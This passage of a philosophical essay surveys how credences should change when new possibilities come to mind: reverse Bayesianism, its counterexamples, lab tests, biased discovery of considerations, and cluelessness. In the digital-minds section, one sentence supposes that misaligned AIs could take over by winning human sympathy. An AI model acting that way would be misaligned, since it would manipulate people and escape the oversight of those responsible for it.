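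The rule doesn't determine the value of what is left in the catch-all either. Suppose the town had thought that the unconceived possibilities favoured neither option on average, so that d was zero, and then a quarter of the catch-all turned out to be worth −60. To keep its old average, the town would have to believe that the other three quarters are worth +20 on average, which would be a strange thing to conclude from discovering a danger. It could instead leave the rest at zero, or decide that the rest is probably bad too. All three responses preserve the old ratios, so the choice between them depends on what the discovery indicates about the possibilities that are still unconceived.

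### When the new thought bears on the old ones

Even the part that the rule does settle is open to challenge. In another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. You now think an affair is less likely, relative to their simply being warm friends, than you did before. This change seems sensible, but it breaks the rule.

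Refinement can have the same effect. When the filmgoer realises that the film's language may be easy or hard, she remembers that the cinema's owner is rather simple-minded and concludes that the language will probably be easy. She associates easy language with thrillers, so her credence in a thriller rises relative to her credence in a comedy.

A defender could say that the filmgoer is only correcting careless reasoning, since she already knew what the owner was like. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she had most of what she needed for the inference but had not considered that a film's language can be easy or hard. Another defence is that she first becomes aware of the new possibilities and keeps her old ratios, and then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that this learning would be oddly spontaneous, because nothing has happened to her except that she had a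 thought.

They also consider a weaker rule, Awareness Rigidity, which requires a person to keep her old credences conditional on the truth lying within the possibilities she previously recognized. In a refinement, this condition excludes nothing, so she would have to keep all her old credences, and the filmgoer is again a counterexample. They leave open whether the weaker rule holds for expansion.

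These cases limit the rule but do not make it useless. If the new possibility has no bearing on the choice between A and B, there is no obvious reason to change the ratio of their credences, although it is difficult to say what "no bearing" means.

### The other tenant and the other tails

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2021) presents two cases that make this very hard. In the first, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob shares with his landlord. You hear singing from the shower, and your credence is 0.5 that it is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so your credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant.

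You had equal credences in "Bob" and "a tenant", so if their ratio stays the same, they must still be equal. But the tenant could now be either Bob or the other tenant, so your credence that it is the other tenant has to be zero, even though you are now aware of that possibility.

The rule still gives the other tenant a credence of zero when it is restricted to incompatible possibilities, as in the formula above. The landlord and "a tenant" are incompatible and had equal credences, and one of them must be singing, so each stays at 0.5. The landlord and Bob are also incompatible and had equal credences, so Bob stays at 0.5 too, which leaves nothing for the other tenant.

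Mahtani's second case is about a fair ten pence coin. You have a credence of 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails, and you think the tails side always shows a lion, so your credence that a lion will land face up is 0.5. Then you become aware that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead. The old credences and the logical relations are the same as in the flat case, but the sensible response is different. Suppose you give the new possibility a credence of 0.1 in each case.

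| | Landlord, or heads | Bob, or lion | Other tenant, or Stonehenge | Any tenant, or tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, in both cases | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| After, in the flat | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| After, with the coin | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

In the flat example, the landlord and Bob should stay equally probable, and "a tenant" should become more probable. In the coin example, heads and tails should stay equally probable, and only the lion should become less probable. A rule that uses only the old credences and the logical relations among the possibilities must treat the two examples alike, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

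Steele and Stefánsson had already restricted reverse Bayesianism in a 2019 draft because of their own counterexamples, and Mahtani tests their version on her cases. The restricted rule requires the ratio of the credences in A and B to stay the same only if the growth in awareness is "evidentially irrelevant" to A versus B. The growth is irrelevant if A and B are both incompatible with the new possibilities, or if the ratio keeps its old value supposing that one of the new possibilities is true.

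The restricted rule works for the flat. The landlord and Bob are both incompatible with another tenant being the singer, so the ratio of their credences stays the same, while the ratio of the landlord to "a tenant" may change. But the rule gives the wrong answer for the coin. Heads and lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so their credences must stay equal. If Stonehenge gets 0.1, heads falls to 0.45 and tails rises to 0.55, so you think a fair coin will probably land tails just because its tails side might show Stonehenge. Mahtani acknowledges that the restricted rule was not designed for cases like hers, which refine one pair of possibilities and expand another at the same time. But she expects such cases to be extremely common, since people often know of only one way something could happen.

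### Looking beyond the old credences

Mahtani concludes that the old credences leave out something that guides the change. Suppose you turn on the kitchen tap, the shower runs cold, and the singer shouts a complaint that shows he is another tenant. If this is your first visit to what looks like shared accommodation, you will be mildly surprised. If you are a close friend of both men and have often stayed in their small flat, you will be astonished. In neither case had you thought of another tenant. Mahtani takes the difference in surprise to show that you already had an attitude to the possibility, which would have shown in your reactions or the bets you accepted. That attitude may even have been a credence. If so, you were less unaware than you seemed, and ordinary conditionalisation can explain the change whenever new evidence prompts the thought.

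The town might therefore get its 0.05 by asking what odds it would have accepted last week if somebody had mentioned native plants. That question is reasonable for farmers, who understand the idea as soon as they hear it, but it would not help Iggy, who lacks the concept of a kangaroo. Mahtani does not claim that her account covers radically new concepts.

In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) tries to save reverse Bayesianism by dividing awareness growth into two stages. In the first, awareness revision, a person works out how her new possibilities relate to her old ones. In the second, belief extension, she then assigns credences, and Roussos reformulates reverse Bayesianism as a rule for this stage. He proposes that people should revise their awareness conservatively, by keeping any earlier reasoning about its structure that the new thought hasn't undermined. In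 the coin example, you might notice that your even split rested on the coin's having two sides, which Stonehenge doesn't affect. In the flat example, your even split rested on a wrong count of the people who might be singing.

Roussos's proposal seems a good description of what sensible people do. However, to tell which part of your reasoning survives, you have to know why you had your original credences. The two sets of credences in Mahtani's cases are identical, so his proposal, like hers, requires information that the credences do not contain.

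On de Canson's "refinement view", awareness growth never involves expansion. The person with the unopened book entertains "novel", "poetry" and "something else". When she hears of short stories, "something else" splits into "short stories" and a smaller "something else", just as "poetry" would split if she learned that some poems are in prose. In both cases she becomes able to distinguish possibilities that she used to lump together. De Canson argues that an orthodox Bayesian needs the catch-all whether or not she ever thinks of anything new, because anyone who has credences in "novel" and "poetry" must also have one in "neither".

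The refinement view does not by itself guarantee that the old ratios stay the same, since the filmgoer's change of mind about thrillers also followed a refinement. Nor would it help someone in Mahtani's position, who had set no credence aside. If you had kept a small credence for "someone else" in the flat, and another for "tails, but not a lion" with the coin, you could have taken the new possibility's credence from the right catch-all in each case and left your other credences unchanged. So it matters where a person puts her catch-alls as well as how large they are. A single catch-all for everything unforeseen would not have been enough for the coin, because you would also have needed to know that any surprise about the picture belongs under tails.

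### What the arguments for conditionalisation support

In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew takes six strong arguments for conditionalisation, the rule for updating on new evidence, and tries to extend them to awareness growth. The extended arguments support three different rules for updating on new possibilities.

In some of the arguments, a person compares plans for responding to evidence before it arrives, and her present credences give the highest expected value to the plan to conditionalise. She can't compare plans for awareness growth in this way, because she can't consider how to respond to a particular new possibility without already having conceived it. Her present credences also don't cover the ways her awareness might grow, so she can't use them to calculate a plan's expected value. These arguments therefore lead to what Pettigrew calls Anything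 Goes, which places no constraint on her new credences.

Other arguments support the Weak Reflection Principle, under which a person's present credence must be a weighted average of the credences she might move to. They show that a person whose plan violates the principle will accept bets that together lose her money whatever happens, or will have less accurate credences than she could have had. Pettigrew uses an example to show that the principle excludes little. Someone has a credence of 1/2 that her friend Jan is on the left and 1/2 that Jan is on the right. She is disposed to lower her credence in "left" to 5/12 if she thinks of a distinction within the left, and to raise it to 7/12 if she thinks of one within the right. The principle permits these bizarre dispositions because 5/12 and 7/12 average to her present credence of 1/2.

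The remaining arguments do not involve plans. They rely on the principle that a person should adopt whichever new credences are best as judged by her old ones. If she has refined her possibilities without learning anything, her old credences are best by that standard, so she should keep them all. Pettigrew calls this Conservatism. In a case of expansion, her old credences do not cover all the possibilities she now has in mind, so she cannot use them to calculate which new credences are best, and the result is again Anything Goes.

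Pettigrew thinks that Conservatism is too strict. Suppose you know nothing about Jan, so you have a credence of 1/3 in each of Jan's being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal. You might reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, as you would have done had you known about them from the start, which raises your credence in "liberal" to 1/2. This counterexample is less persuasive than Mahtani's. Anyone who divides her credence equally in this way can raise the probability of "liberal" as high as she likes by drawing more distinctions among liberals. The policy also closely resembles the habit Fox and Clemen found in people who divide probability evenly among whatever categories they see. Pettigrew replies that the usual hierarchy of political categories is somewhat arbitrary and carries no information about how many people hold each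 view.

Pettigrew's broader conclusion does not depend on that example. A person's old credences can guide her only while she still accepts them as her own view of the world, and a new possibility can make her stop accepting them. Usually this affects only some of her credences. Thinking of a new political position may unsettle her opinions about Jan's politics, but not about how many white rhinos are left. Pettigrew thinks that when this happens is a question about psychology, which no rule of rationality settles.

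He does describe one way in which old credences can become untenable. With credences of 0.625 and 0.375, the town would pay 62.5p for a bet that returns £1 if the insect controls the pest as foreseen, and 37.5p for one that returns £1 if nothing changes. It gets its £1 back in either case, but loses it if the insect attacks native species. Once the town has conceived this third hypothesis, it can see that the two bets together could lose money and could not make any. That gives it a reason to change its credences, but doesn't show what the new ones should be.

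Schipper describes an orderly procedure by which a person might drop her old credences. The person has degrees of confidence in several candidate sets of credences, called second-order beliefs, and uses the candidate in which she is most confident. Suppose she is 90% confident in giving rain and no rain 1/2 each, and 10% confident in giving them 2/3 and 1/3, so she uses the even split. Then it occurs to her for the first time that the day might be windy or calm.

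Reverse Bayesianism does not determine how to divide rain into windy and calm rain, so each candidate has many permissible successors. Suppose she spreads the 90% evenly over ten successors of the even split, at 9% each, and puts the 10% on one successor of the other candidate. She is now more confident in that successor than in any other, so she switches to it and thinks rain twice as likely as no rain, although her second-order beliefs followed reverse Bayesianism exactly. The same reversal can happen however small the doubt is. If it were 1%, she could spread the other 99% evenly over a hundred successors of the even split.

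The reversal happens because she uses only the most probable candidate. If she averaged over all of them, her credence in rain would be 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.52, both before and after. Schipper says this choice gives the procedure a non-Bayesian flavour. He thinks the procedure suits experiences that transform a person's outlook, and that ordinary reverse Bayesianism is more plausible for lesser discoveries.

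### Laboratory tests

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, tested whether people keep their old ratios. They showed 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190. The participants, who did not know these numbers, watched 20 draws with replacement and estimated the probability of each prize. The experimenters then revealed a new prize, worth 15 tokens for some groups and 375 for others, and added 15 balls carrying it from a second urn to the first. Everyone estimated the probabilities again, with money at stake for accuracy.

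Some participants had heard at the start that the urn contained "two and only two prizes", while others had heard that new balls might be added at any point. The new prize was either high or low, which made four groups. The average change in the ratio between the two old prizes ranged from −0.039 to 0.016 across the groups, when the true ratio was about 0.67. Participants had lowered their estimates for both old prizes, so they had not simply repeated their earlier answers. One statistical test found a departure from the rule in the group that had heard the warning and then saw the high prize. In that group, 61 people raised the ratio and 29 lowered it, but most of the changes were tiny.

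Individual responses varied a good deal around the averages, and only 68 of the 343 people in the analysis kept their ratio exactly constant. The experiment therefore shows that people do not consistently shift the ratio in one direction, but not that each of them follows the rule. The researchers had also told everyone that the new urn contained none of the old prizes. This gave nobody a reason to change the old ratio, so even critics of reverse Bayesianism would expect it to hold. The experiment did not test cases like the surprise party or the coin with Stonehenge on it.

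The participants also gave the catch-all, meaning prizes they had not yet seen, an average probability of zero, and most still gave it zero after the surprise. In a second experiment, participants drew marbles from a digital urn without knowing which colours it held, and the researchers asked them directly about colours that had not yet appeared. About a third still expected a new colour after the last draw.

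A constant ratio could also mean that people had not reconsidered their beliefs. Becker (2023) set out to address this worry in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*. In this follow-up, 241 participants drew 40 times from each of three virtual urns, knowing that the contents might change after a certain point. Half of them also knew that the new contents would be five equally likely colours. According to the published paper, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), people followed reverse Bayesianism when the new situation contained parts of the old one. When a complete change was possible, they eventually replaced their old view of the situation with a different one. That is roughly what Pettigrew would expect of people who were no longer bound by their old credences, although these participants had also seen new draws, so awareness growth was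 not the only influence on their beliefs.

### Conceiving a possibility and learning that one has conceived it

In the first of these experiments, people became aware of a new prize and learned at the same time that it was in the urn. Awareness and evidence often arrive together outside the laboratory too. When somebody saw the insect on the shrub, the townspeople gained a new hypothesis and some evidence for it, since an insect that lands on a plant is a little more likely to eat it. If a councillor had instead thought of the idea without anyone seeing the insect there, the townspeople would have gained the hypothesis without that evidence.

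In both cases the town also learns that its list lacked a serious possibility until today. It could have had a credence in this beforehand. As Steele and Stefánsson observe in their book, people can predict that they will become more aware, but not what they will become aware of. A councillor can estimate how likely the town is to think of another serious danger by the end of the month without having a particular danger in mind. If the town does think of one, she can conditionalise on that fact in the usual way, even though she had no earlier credence in the danger itself.

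The two changes can have opposite effects on the town's credence in the catch-all. Taking native plants out of the catch-all lowers it, but learning that the list was incomplete may raise it by making the town think that more is missing. Suppose the town's credence in something outside the original two hypotheses rose from 0.2 to 0.26, and 0.05 of that went to native plants. The catch-all would end up at 0.21, slightly higher than before the discovery, and the original two hypotheses would share the remaining 0.74, still in the ratio of 5 to 3. Becker and colleagues point out that Karni and Vierø's theory allows the credence in what remains unknown to rise or fall after a discovery.

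This also strengthens the two-step defence of reverse Bayesianism, at least in some cases. Steele and Stefánsson complained that the learning in the second step has no source. That seems right for the filmgoer, who only drew an inference. But the town has learned something definite, and how much it has learned depends on how it came to conceive the new hypothesis. If one town asked a botanist to spend a week looking for faults in its list and got only this objection, it would have different evidence about how much else is missing than a town that thought of the same hypothesis by accident.

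## What conceived considerations indicate about the unconceived ones

Before anyone thought of native plants, the town had ten considerations, eight in favour of releasing the insect and two against. It now has an eleventh, which counts against release. One councillor takes this as a sign that there are more dangers to discover. Another thinks the opposite, since the town now has one fewer danger left to find. Either could be right, depending on what the town believes about the considerations nobody has found.

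To compare the two views, suppose a pool contains every consideration that bears on the decision, including those nobody has thought of. Considerations in favour of release are positive, the others are negative, and we assume for now that all have equal weight. The town's list is a sample from this pool. If most of the considerations left in the pool are negative, then d, the average advantage of release if the catch-all is true, is probably negative too.

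### One more consideration against release

A Bayesian who learns "we have just thought of a negative consideration" should ask how probable that was for each possible share of negative considerations in the pool. Suppose the town gives equal credence to 20% and 50% of the remaining considerations being negative. If it discovers them at random, a negative discovery is two and a half times as probable when the share is 50%, so its credence in 50% rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. But if the mayor had asked someone to keep looking until they found an objection, they would have found one in either case, so the town learns nothing about the share from the new consideration being negative.

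Usually the town would have more than two make-ups in mind. Suppose it began with a uniform prior, which treats every share of negatives from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and that it discovers considerations at random. After n discoveries, k of them negative, the chance that the next one is negative is

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

With two negatives out of ten, this is 3/12, or 25%. With three out of eleven, it is 4/13, or about 31%, so the first councillor is right. The formula also holds for a small pool if every possible number of negatives was equally likely at the start. In a pool of 20, the expected number of negatives still to find rises from 2.5 to about 2.8, even though the town has found one more.

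Now suppose a regulator has assessed the whole pool and told the town only that it holds ten positives and ten negatives. After finding eight positives and two negatives, the town knows that eight of the remaining ten are negative, or 80%. After it finds a third negative, seven of the remaining nine are negative, or about 78%. Here the second councillor is right, because the town already knew the mix and the discovery only left one fewer negative to find.

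Neither is right if the town thinks that each consideration is positive or negative independently of the others, as if by the toss of a fair coin. The chance that the next one is negative then stays at 50% whatever the town has found.

People rarely know the mix in advance, so the first councillor's reasoning will usually be closer to the truth. But her conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a town's expectations depend much more on its starting assumption than on the discovery. After the discovery, a town that started with the uniform prior is more pessimistic about the remainder but still expects about 69% of it to be positive. A town that started with the regulator's figures is slightly more optimistic but still expects most of the remainder to be negative.

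### Biased discovery

These calculations also assume that the town is equally likely to notice any consideration in the pool. If the councillors are desperate to get rid of the pest, benefits may come to mind more easily than harms. Let b be the number of times easier it is to notice a positive consideration than a negative one. In a pool so large that a few discoveries hardly change the mix, the odds of positive to negative among the discoveries are b times the odds in the pool. So

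true odds = observed odds / b.

The town's original list had observed odds of 8 to 2, or 4.

| How easy positives are to notice, compared with negatives | True odds, positive to negative | Negative share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Half as easy | 8 to 1 | 11% |
| Equally easy | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| Four times as easy | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Eight times as easy | 1 to 2 | 67% |

The town can't work out from its list which row it is in, because in every row each discovery has an 80% chance of being positive. A longer list wouldn't help, since even with 800 positives and 200 negatives the town could be very sure of the observed odds but would know no more about b. *Categorizing Selection Effects* makes the same point about data in general, that collecting more data through a biased selection process only makes the wrong conclusion more statistically significant.

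A town with prior opinions about the pool can draw a conclusion about the bias. Suppose it is certain that the pool is evenly mixed, and thinks positives are either as easy to notice as negatives or eight times as easy, with equal probability. A list of eight positives and two negatives had a probability of about 0.04 in the first case and 0.22 in the second, so the town's credence in the strong bias should rise from 0.5 to about 0.83. Another town could draw a different conclusion from the same list because of its prior beliefs. If it was convinced that its search was fair, it would conclude that most of the pool is positive.

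This can happen without anyone being dishonest or bad at reasoning. *Ideological Bayesians* describes the fans and critics of a man called Polder. Some notice when he is insightful and others when he is aggressive. They judge each incident correctly but are wrong about him overall, even though they all update as Bayesians do. Other people forget that they have seen only a sample. In the experiments in *What You See Is All There Is*, a substantial fraction of participants treated the average of the information they saw as the average for the whole population. Many of them did not even think of the information they had not seen.

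The considerations may also differ in weight, and the effects of bias and weight multiply. If positive considerations are twice as easy to notice as negative ones, but negative ones weigh twice as much, then a list with four positives for every negative comes from a pool in which the total positive and negative weights are equal.

### Digital minds

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, thinks that people who want to do good on the largest scale cannot solve this problem. His example is advocacy for the welfare of digital minds, AI systems whose experiences might matter morally. Suppose someone who favours this work realises that it could help misaligned AIs, which do not share human goals, to take over by winning human sympathy. She then has to decide whether to become more pessimistic about the other possibilities in the catch-all,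 and if so, by how much.

To conditionalise on having thought of this, she needs to know how likely she was to think of it given various contents of the catch-all. DiGiovanni doubts that she has any basis for these likelihoods, because she would have to describe how people explore a vast space of hypotheses, some of which might overturn her whole picture of the world. He accepts that likelihoods are rough in everyday problems too, but there any reasonable figures usually lead to the same choice.

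He also expects the search for hypotheses to be biased in more than one direction. People who like to take action may think more readily of hypotheses that make their projects look good. A fear of risk that they would not endorse on reflection may draw their attention to hypotheses that make the projects look bad. The hypotheses they think of also depend on their interests, what they happen to read, the ideas their community started with, and which parts of the universe they can observe. A set of conceived hypotheses that makes a strategy look good is therefore compatible with a catch-all that is roughly neutral, very favourable or very unfavourable.

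When DiGiovanni summarised the argument in June 2026, Robi Rahman commented that this was great news, because if a discovery tells us the direction of our bias, we should correct our estimates and act on the better ones. DiGiovanni replied that the information suggests several directions and the overall update is ambiguous, which is different from having no update to make. The town's two councillors show how this can happen. If the town can't say how much it knew about the mix to begin with, it can't say whether its new consideration should make it more or less pessimistic about the rest.

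The sampling model also shows how much bias DiGiovanni's argument needs. With eight positives and two negatives, the rest of a large pool favours release unless the bias times the relative weight of the negatives is more than 4. With eleven positives and nine negatives, the threshold is about 1.2. In the *AMA*, the user who asked on Claude's behalf also wanted to know whether the hypotheses about bias support only a limited spread of views about the catch-all, since people have conceived of those hypotheses and can weigh them. This seems a good question. A taste for action could easily make benefits 1.2 times as easy to notice as harms, but a list of possible biases would not be enough evidence for a factor of 4.

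DiGiovanni has a stronger case on weight. There is a limit to how bad an effect on one district's plants can be, but someone who cares equally about all beings everywhere has to allow for effects enormously larger than those she has thought of. If she can't limit the relative weight of the unseen negatives or the unseen positives, knowing that the bias in noticing them is below 4 doesn't help much.

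### Extrapolating from the list

Extrapolating from the awareness set means expecting the unconceived considerations to lean the same way as the conceived ones. DiGiovanni rejects this because he thinks the conceived considerations are not a representative sample and sees no reason to assume that the biases cancel out.

A defender of extrapolation can allow for some bias. The town, for example, can assume some bias towards positives and still expect the rest of the pool to favour release, as long as the bias and the weights together stay below the break-even figure of 4. DiGiovanni also extrapolates when he argues that past discoveries which reversed the apparent value of a project are evidence of more reversals to come. His sample may be biased too, because people tell stories about the times they turned out to be wrong and rarely about the times a second look confirmed their first judgment.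 He can reply that he needs less from his sample, because he uses it only to argue that large surprises remain, whereas the defender of extrapolation needs to know which side they tend to favour.

In a discussion of *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), the forum author unsharp explicitly extrapolates from conceived considerations to unconceived ones. The discussion concerns building capacity, which means putting people with good values in a better position to act later, for example by saving money or doing research. Unsharp thinks the known arguments for the best capacity-building strategies are stronger than the known arguments against them, and that this justifies some preference for those strategies. DiGiovanni answers that the unintended effects may well dominate the intended ones, and that we understand the unintended effects only very coarsely. Unsharp accepts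 both points but thinks they weaken the justification without removing it. They disagree partly about whether the known arguments are a representative sample. If the unintended effects differ in kind from the intended ones and have different causes, strong arguments about the intended effects are poor evidence about the unintended ones.

The best defence of extrapolation I could give the town would not require the list to be representative. West (2026) offers a defence of this type in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, arguing that people tend to think of the most important considerations first, so the ones they haven't thought of yet are mostly minor. For example, someone deciding between two research projects will first ask how soon each could finish and how useful the results would be, and will ask only much later which project her friend Bob would find cooler.

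West measures what remains by how much further thought is likely to change the estimate. Let v be a person's current estimate of how much better option A is than option B. West assumes that a rational person can't predict whether more thought will raise or lower v, because if she could, she should change it now. Let R be the sum of the squares of all the changes she expects from further thought. Then a standard result in probability theory, Cantelli's inequality, limits the chance that unlimited thought would reverse her ranking:

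P(reversal) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R).

Suppose the town's estimates of the advantage of release have been 8, 4, 6 and 5 units, so the changes were 4, 2 and 1. If the typical size of a change keeps halving, R is 0.25 + 0.0625 + …, or one third, and the chance of a reversal is at most 1/76, about 1.3%. Then someone thinks of native plants, and the estimate drops by 3, to 2, so the changes are no longer shrinking. If the town now expects R to be 9, the chance of a reversal is at most 9/13, about 69%. West intends the method to work this way, so that a large surprise makes a person less confident that she has finished.

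Chess programs do something similar. Stockfish, the leading chess engine, searches longer when its choice of best move keeps changing and stops once the choice has settled. A commenter, Pedro Afonso, objected that engines judge positions well because they have trained on a huge number of games, and that they can fail badly in unfamiliar positions. West replied that the inequality holds for any distribution, but conceded that the estimate of R has no such guarantee. This matters because in the town's case the estimate changed from one third to 9 in a single step.

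West's argument covers only what people could work out from facts they already have, and it ranks considerations by how important they are according to those people's own beliefs. Bob might become an influential politician, in which case his opinion of the project may have mattered most. West accepts this and regards it as ordinary uncertainty about the world. The argument may or may not cover the native plants. If the farmers already knew that the insect eats many sorts of leaves, more thought would have been enough, but if nobody knew what it eats, they needed to find out.

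Biased discovery also challenges the assumption that a person can't predict which way she will change her mind. If positive considerations are easier to notice, a small pool will run out of them first, and later discoveries will be mostly negative. A town that ignored this would repeatedly lower its estimate. West's inequality applies only to a town that has already corrected for the bias, so it can't replace the correction.

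People disagree about whether large considerations come first. DiGiovanni points to a history of discovering new scales of impact, running from small to large. People who set out to reduce human poverty may notice that farmed animals are more numerous than people, then that wild animals are more numerous still, and then that beings in the far future could outnumber them all. In the *AMA*, West had described a different experience of effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. When he joined, people talked a lot about finding new causes and crucial considerations. By 2026, he thought, they were mostly discussing more precise versions of what they had discussed in 2016. He acknowledged that they might be bad at this research, or that the next big change might not have arrived yet. Another participant thought the movement was too young to settle the matter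 and suggested looking at much older cases such as gunpowder, which people developed while seeking eternal life, without any idea of guns.

### Extrapolating from past strategies

The town could look at what happened to other towns that released insects, instead of extrapolating from a list of considerations. The outcome of an earlier release includes the effects that nobody had thought of, so the town doesn't need to know how likely people were to think of them. If 80 of 100 similar releases did more good than harm over thirty years, that is evidence about the town's own release, including the effects covered by its catch-all.

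The same reasoning applies to broad strategies. The writer Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who could not have foreseen most of the next two centuries but might have guessed that peace, philosophical reflection and wisdom were worth promoting. If promoting them worked well despite everything the altruist was unaware of, perhaps it will work well again.

DiGiovanni agrees that past success can justify a choice when the new problem resembles the old ones and people understand the mechanisms. But he thinks past success is weak evidence about what is best for all beings across the cosmos. Peace and reflection helped people in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries through familiar social and economic forces, which may not determine how things go when civilisations spread through space. Whether past choices succeeded also depends on the goal, since someone who wanted above all to save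 immortal souls would consider the philosophical reflection of the last two centuries a disaster.

How convincing this is depends on how similar the cases need to be. Although the next insect is never exactly like the last, the town would be foolish to ignore 100 earlier releases. But it can check whether those releases are a good guide, for example by using the first 50 to predict the next 50. Nobody can run that check for effects on the whole future, because nobody has seen those effects in even one case.

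### Estimating the bias

The town can sometimes use independent searchers to estimate the bias in its own search. Suppose two teams work separately, and each lists 16 positive considerations and 4 negative ones. Eight positives and one negative appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's positives and a quarter of its negatives, which suggests that positives are twice as easy to find. The odds of positive to negative on each list are 4 to 1, so the true odds are about 2 to 1.

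The overlaps also give an estimate of how many considerations both teams missed. If the second team finds half of all positives and a quarter of all negatives, the pool holds 32 positives and 16 negatives. Together the teams have found 24 different positives and 7 different negatives, which leaves 8 positives and 9 negatives. The remaining considerations lean slightly against release, although both teams' lists were four to one in favour.

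With numbers this small, the estimate could easily change. If one more negative had appeared on both lists, the second team would have found half of each kind, with no sign of bias, and the remainder would be 8 positives and 2 negatives. The teams also need to be independent, as the two ecologists did. If shared reading inflated both overlaps in the same proportion, the estimated odds in the pool would still be right, but a shared blind spot for certain harms would make them too favourable to release. Recruiting one team from the growers and the other from a conservation group would make a shared blind spot less likely.

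A dated record of discoveries can be informative for a different reason. A run of late negatives is some evidence that the early list was biased towards positives. If a pool contains ten positives and ten negatives, and positives are eight times as easy to notice, the first ten discoveries would on average be about eight positives and two negatives, the same as the town's list. Few positives would then be left, so the next five would be about two positives and three negatives. With no bias, the mix would on average stay the same.

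A later shift toward negative considerations is only some evidence that the earlier search was biased, because the searchers may have changed. Supporters often draw up the first list and critics join later, in which case the late negatives reflect the critics' own bias. If the pool of considerations is very large, the ones that are easy to find never run out, so the mix would stay the same even if the search was badly biased. To judge bias from the mix, the town would need to know who was searching at each date and have some reason to think the pool is small.

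The most direct method is to compare old lists with what eventually happened. Suppose the promoters of earlier releases had written down 60% of the benefits that later appeared and 15% of the harms. If the town's search is similar, its list of eight positives and two negatives implies about 13 of each in total, so it has missed about 5 positives and 11 negatives. This assumes that people afterwards noticed harms as reliably as benefits, which may be false if, for example, nobody was counting native plants.

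An advocate for digital minds could use independent teams and dated records, but she has no completed cases to compare with old lists. Her teams will also have grown up on the same planet in the same century, so they may share blind spots about the far future that no choice of members would remove. As a partial substitute, DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where crucial considerations have turned up at different rates, to see which methods remain most accurate as the rate increases. In the *AMA*, though, he doubted that accuracy over years would carry over to the far future with the precision that altruists need.

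## Whether unconceived considerations cancel out

If nobody can tell whether the unconceived considerations favour releasing the insect or keeping it caged, one might argue that the town should expect them to cancel out and act only on the considerations it has thought of.

DiGiovanni calls this view Symmetry. Let P(C | A) be the credence in the catch-all if the town chooses option A, and V(A | C) the expected value of A if the catch-all is true. According to Symmetry,

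P(C | A) × V(A | C) − P(C | B) × V(B | C) = 0

for every pair of options A and B. The left-hand side is the net contribution of the catch-all. In the town's case both probabilities are 0.2, so the equation becomes 0.2d = 0, which means that d, the average advantage of release if the catch-all is true, is zero. If the town has imprecise credences, the equation has to hold under every distribution in its set. Symmetry is therefore much stronger than an admission of ignorance. A town whose distributions put d anywhere from −30 to 30 doesn't know which way the catch-all leans either, but it does not think that d is zero.

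### Cancelling in fact and in expectation

Symmetry is easy to confuse with a claim about what will actually happen. In another paper called *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. The delay can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. Everything that child does is then partly a consequence of the decision to help. Over the centuries, the decision affects the identities of more and more people.

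Greaves points out that the good and bad effects of a decision almost certainly won't cancel out, even roughly. Suppose the decision has n independent effects, each as likely to be worth +1 as −1. Their sum will typically be about √n away from zero, which is 10 for a hundred effects and 1,000 for a million. The benefit to the old lady is tiny by comparison, so the chance that helping her turns out for the best is close to one half.

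Expected values can still cancel exactly. Greaves argues that for any story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does. If a person gives each story a credence of q, and the dictator would make the world worse by L, the two stories contribute −qL and +qL to the expected advantage of helping. If all the unforeseeable effects cancel in this way, only the foreseeable ones matter to the comparison. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and thinks it is harmless.

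The town's decision has effects of this kind too. For instance, the lorry that takes the insects to the fields will hold up traffic and so change who is born. But the catch-all also includes ecological effects that nobody has thought of, and these don't come in matching pairs. Released insects can breed, spread and eat things that caged insects can't reach, so a story about an unforeseen infestation usually becomes much less plausible if we replace "release" with "keep caged". A defender of Symmetry needs a different argument for these effects.

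### The principle of indifference

Greaves's pairing relies on a version of the principle of indifference. Suppose Q₁ to Qₙ are incompatible propositions, a person has no more reason to believe any one of them than any other, and Q is the proposition that one of them is true. The principle then requires that

P(Qᵢ | Q) = P(Qⱼ | Q)

for any two of them. A defender of Symmetry could apply this to the catch-all directly. The town has no more reason to think that the unconceived possibilities favour release than that they favour the cage, so it should give each a credence of 0.5.

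The standard objection is that the answer depends on how you divide the possibilities, as it did with Jan's politics. In Greaves's example, all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour. Red gets a credence of 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/n if they are the n possible colours.

The town has the same problem. Suppose any unforeseen harm would be worth −30 and any unforeseen benefit +30. If the town divides the catch-all into harm and benefit and gives each half the probability, d is zero. If it divides the catch-all into harm to plants, harm to animals and benefit, each gets a third of the probability and d is −10. If it keeps harm as one category and splits benefit in two, d is +10. The two-way division gives zero only because the harm and the benefit are the same size. With equal chances of a 10-unit benefit and a 40-unit harm, d would be −15.

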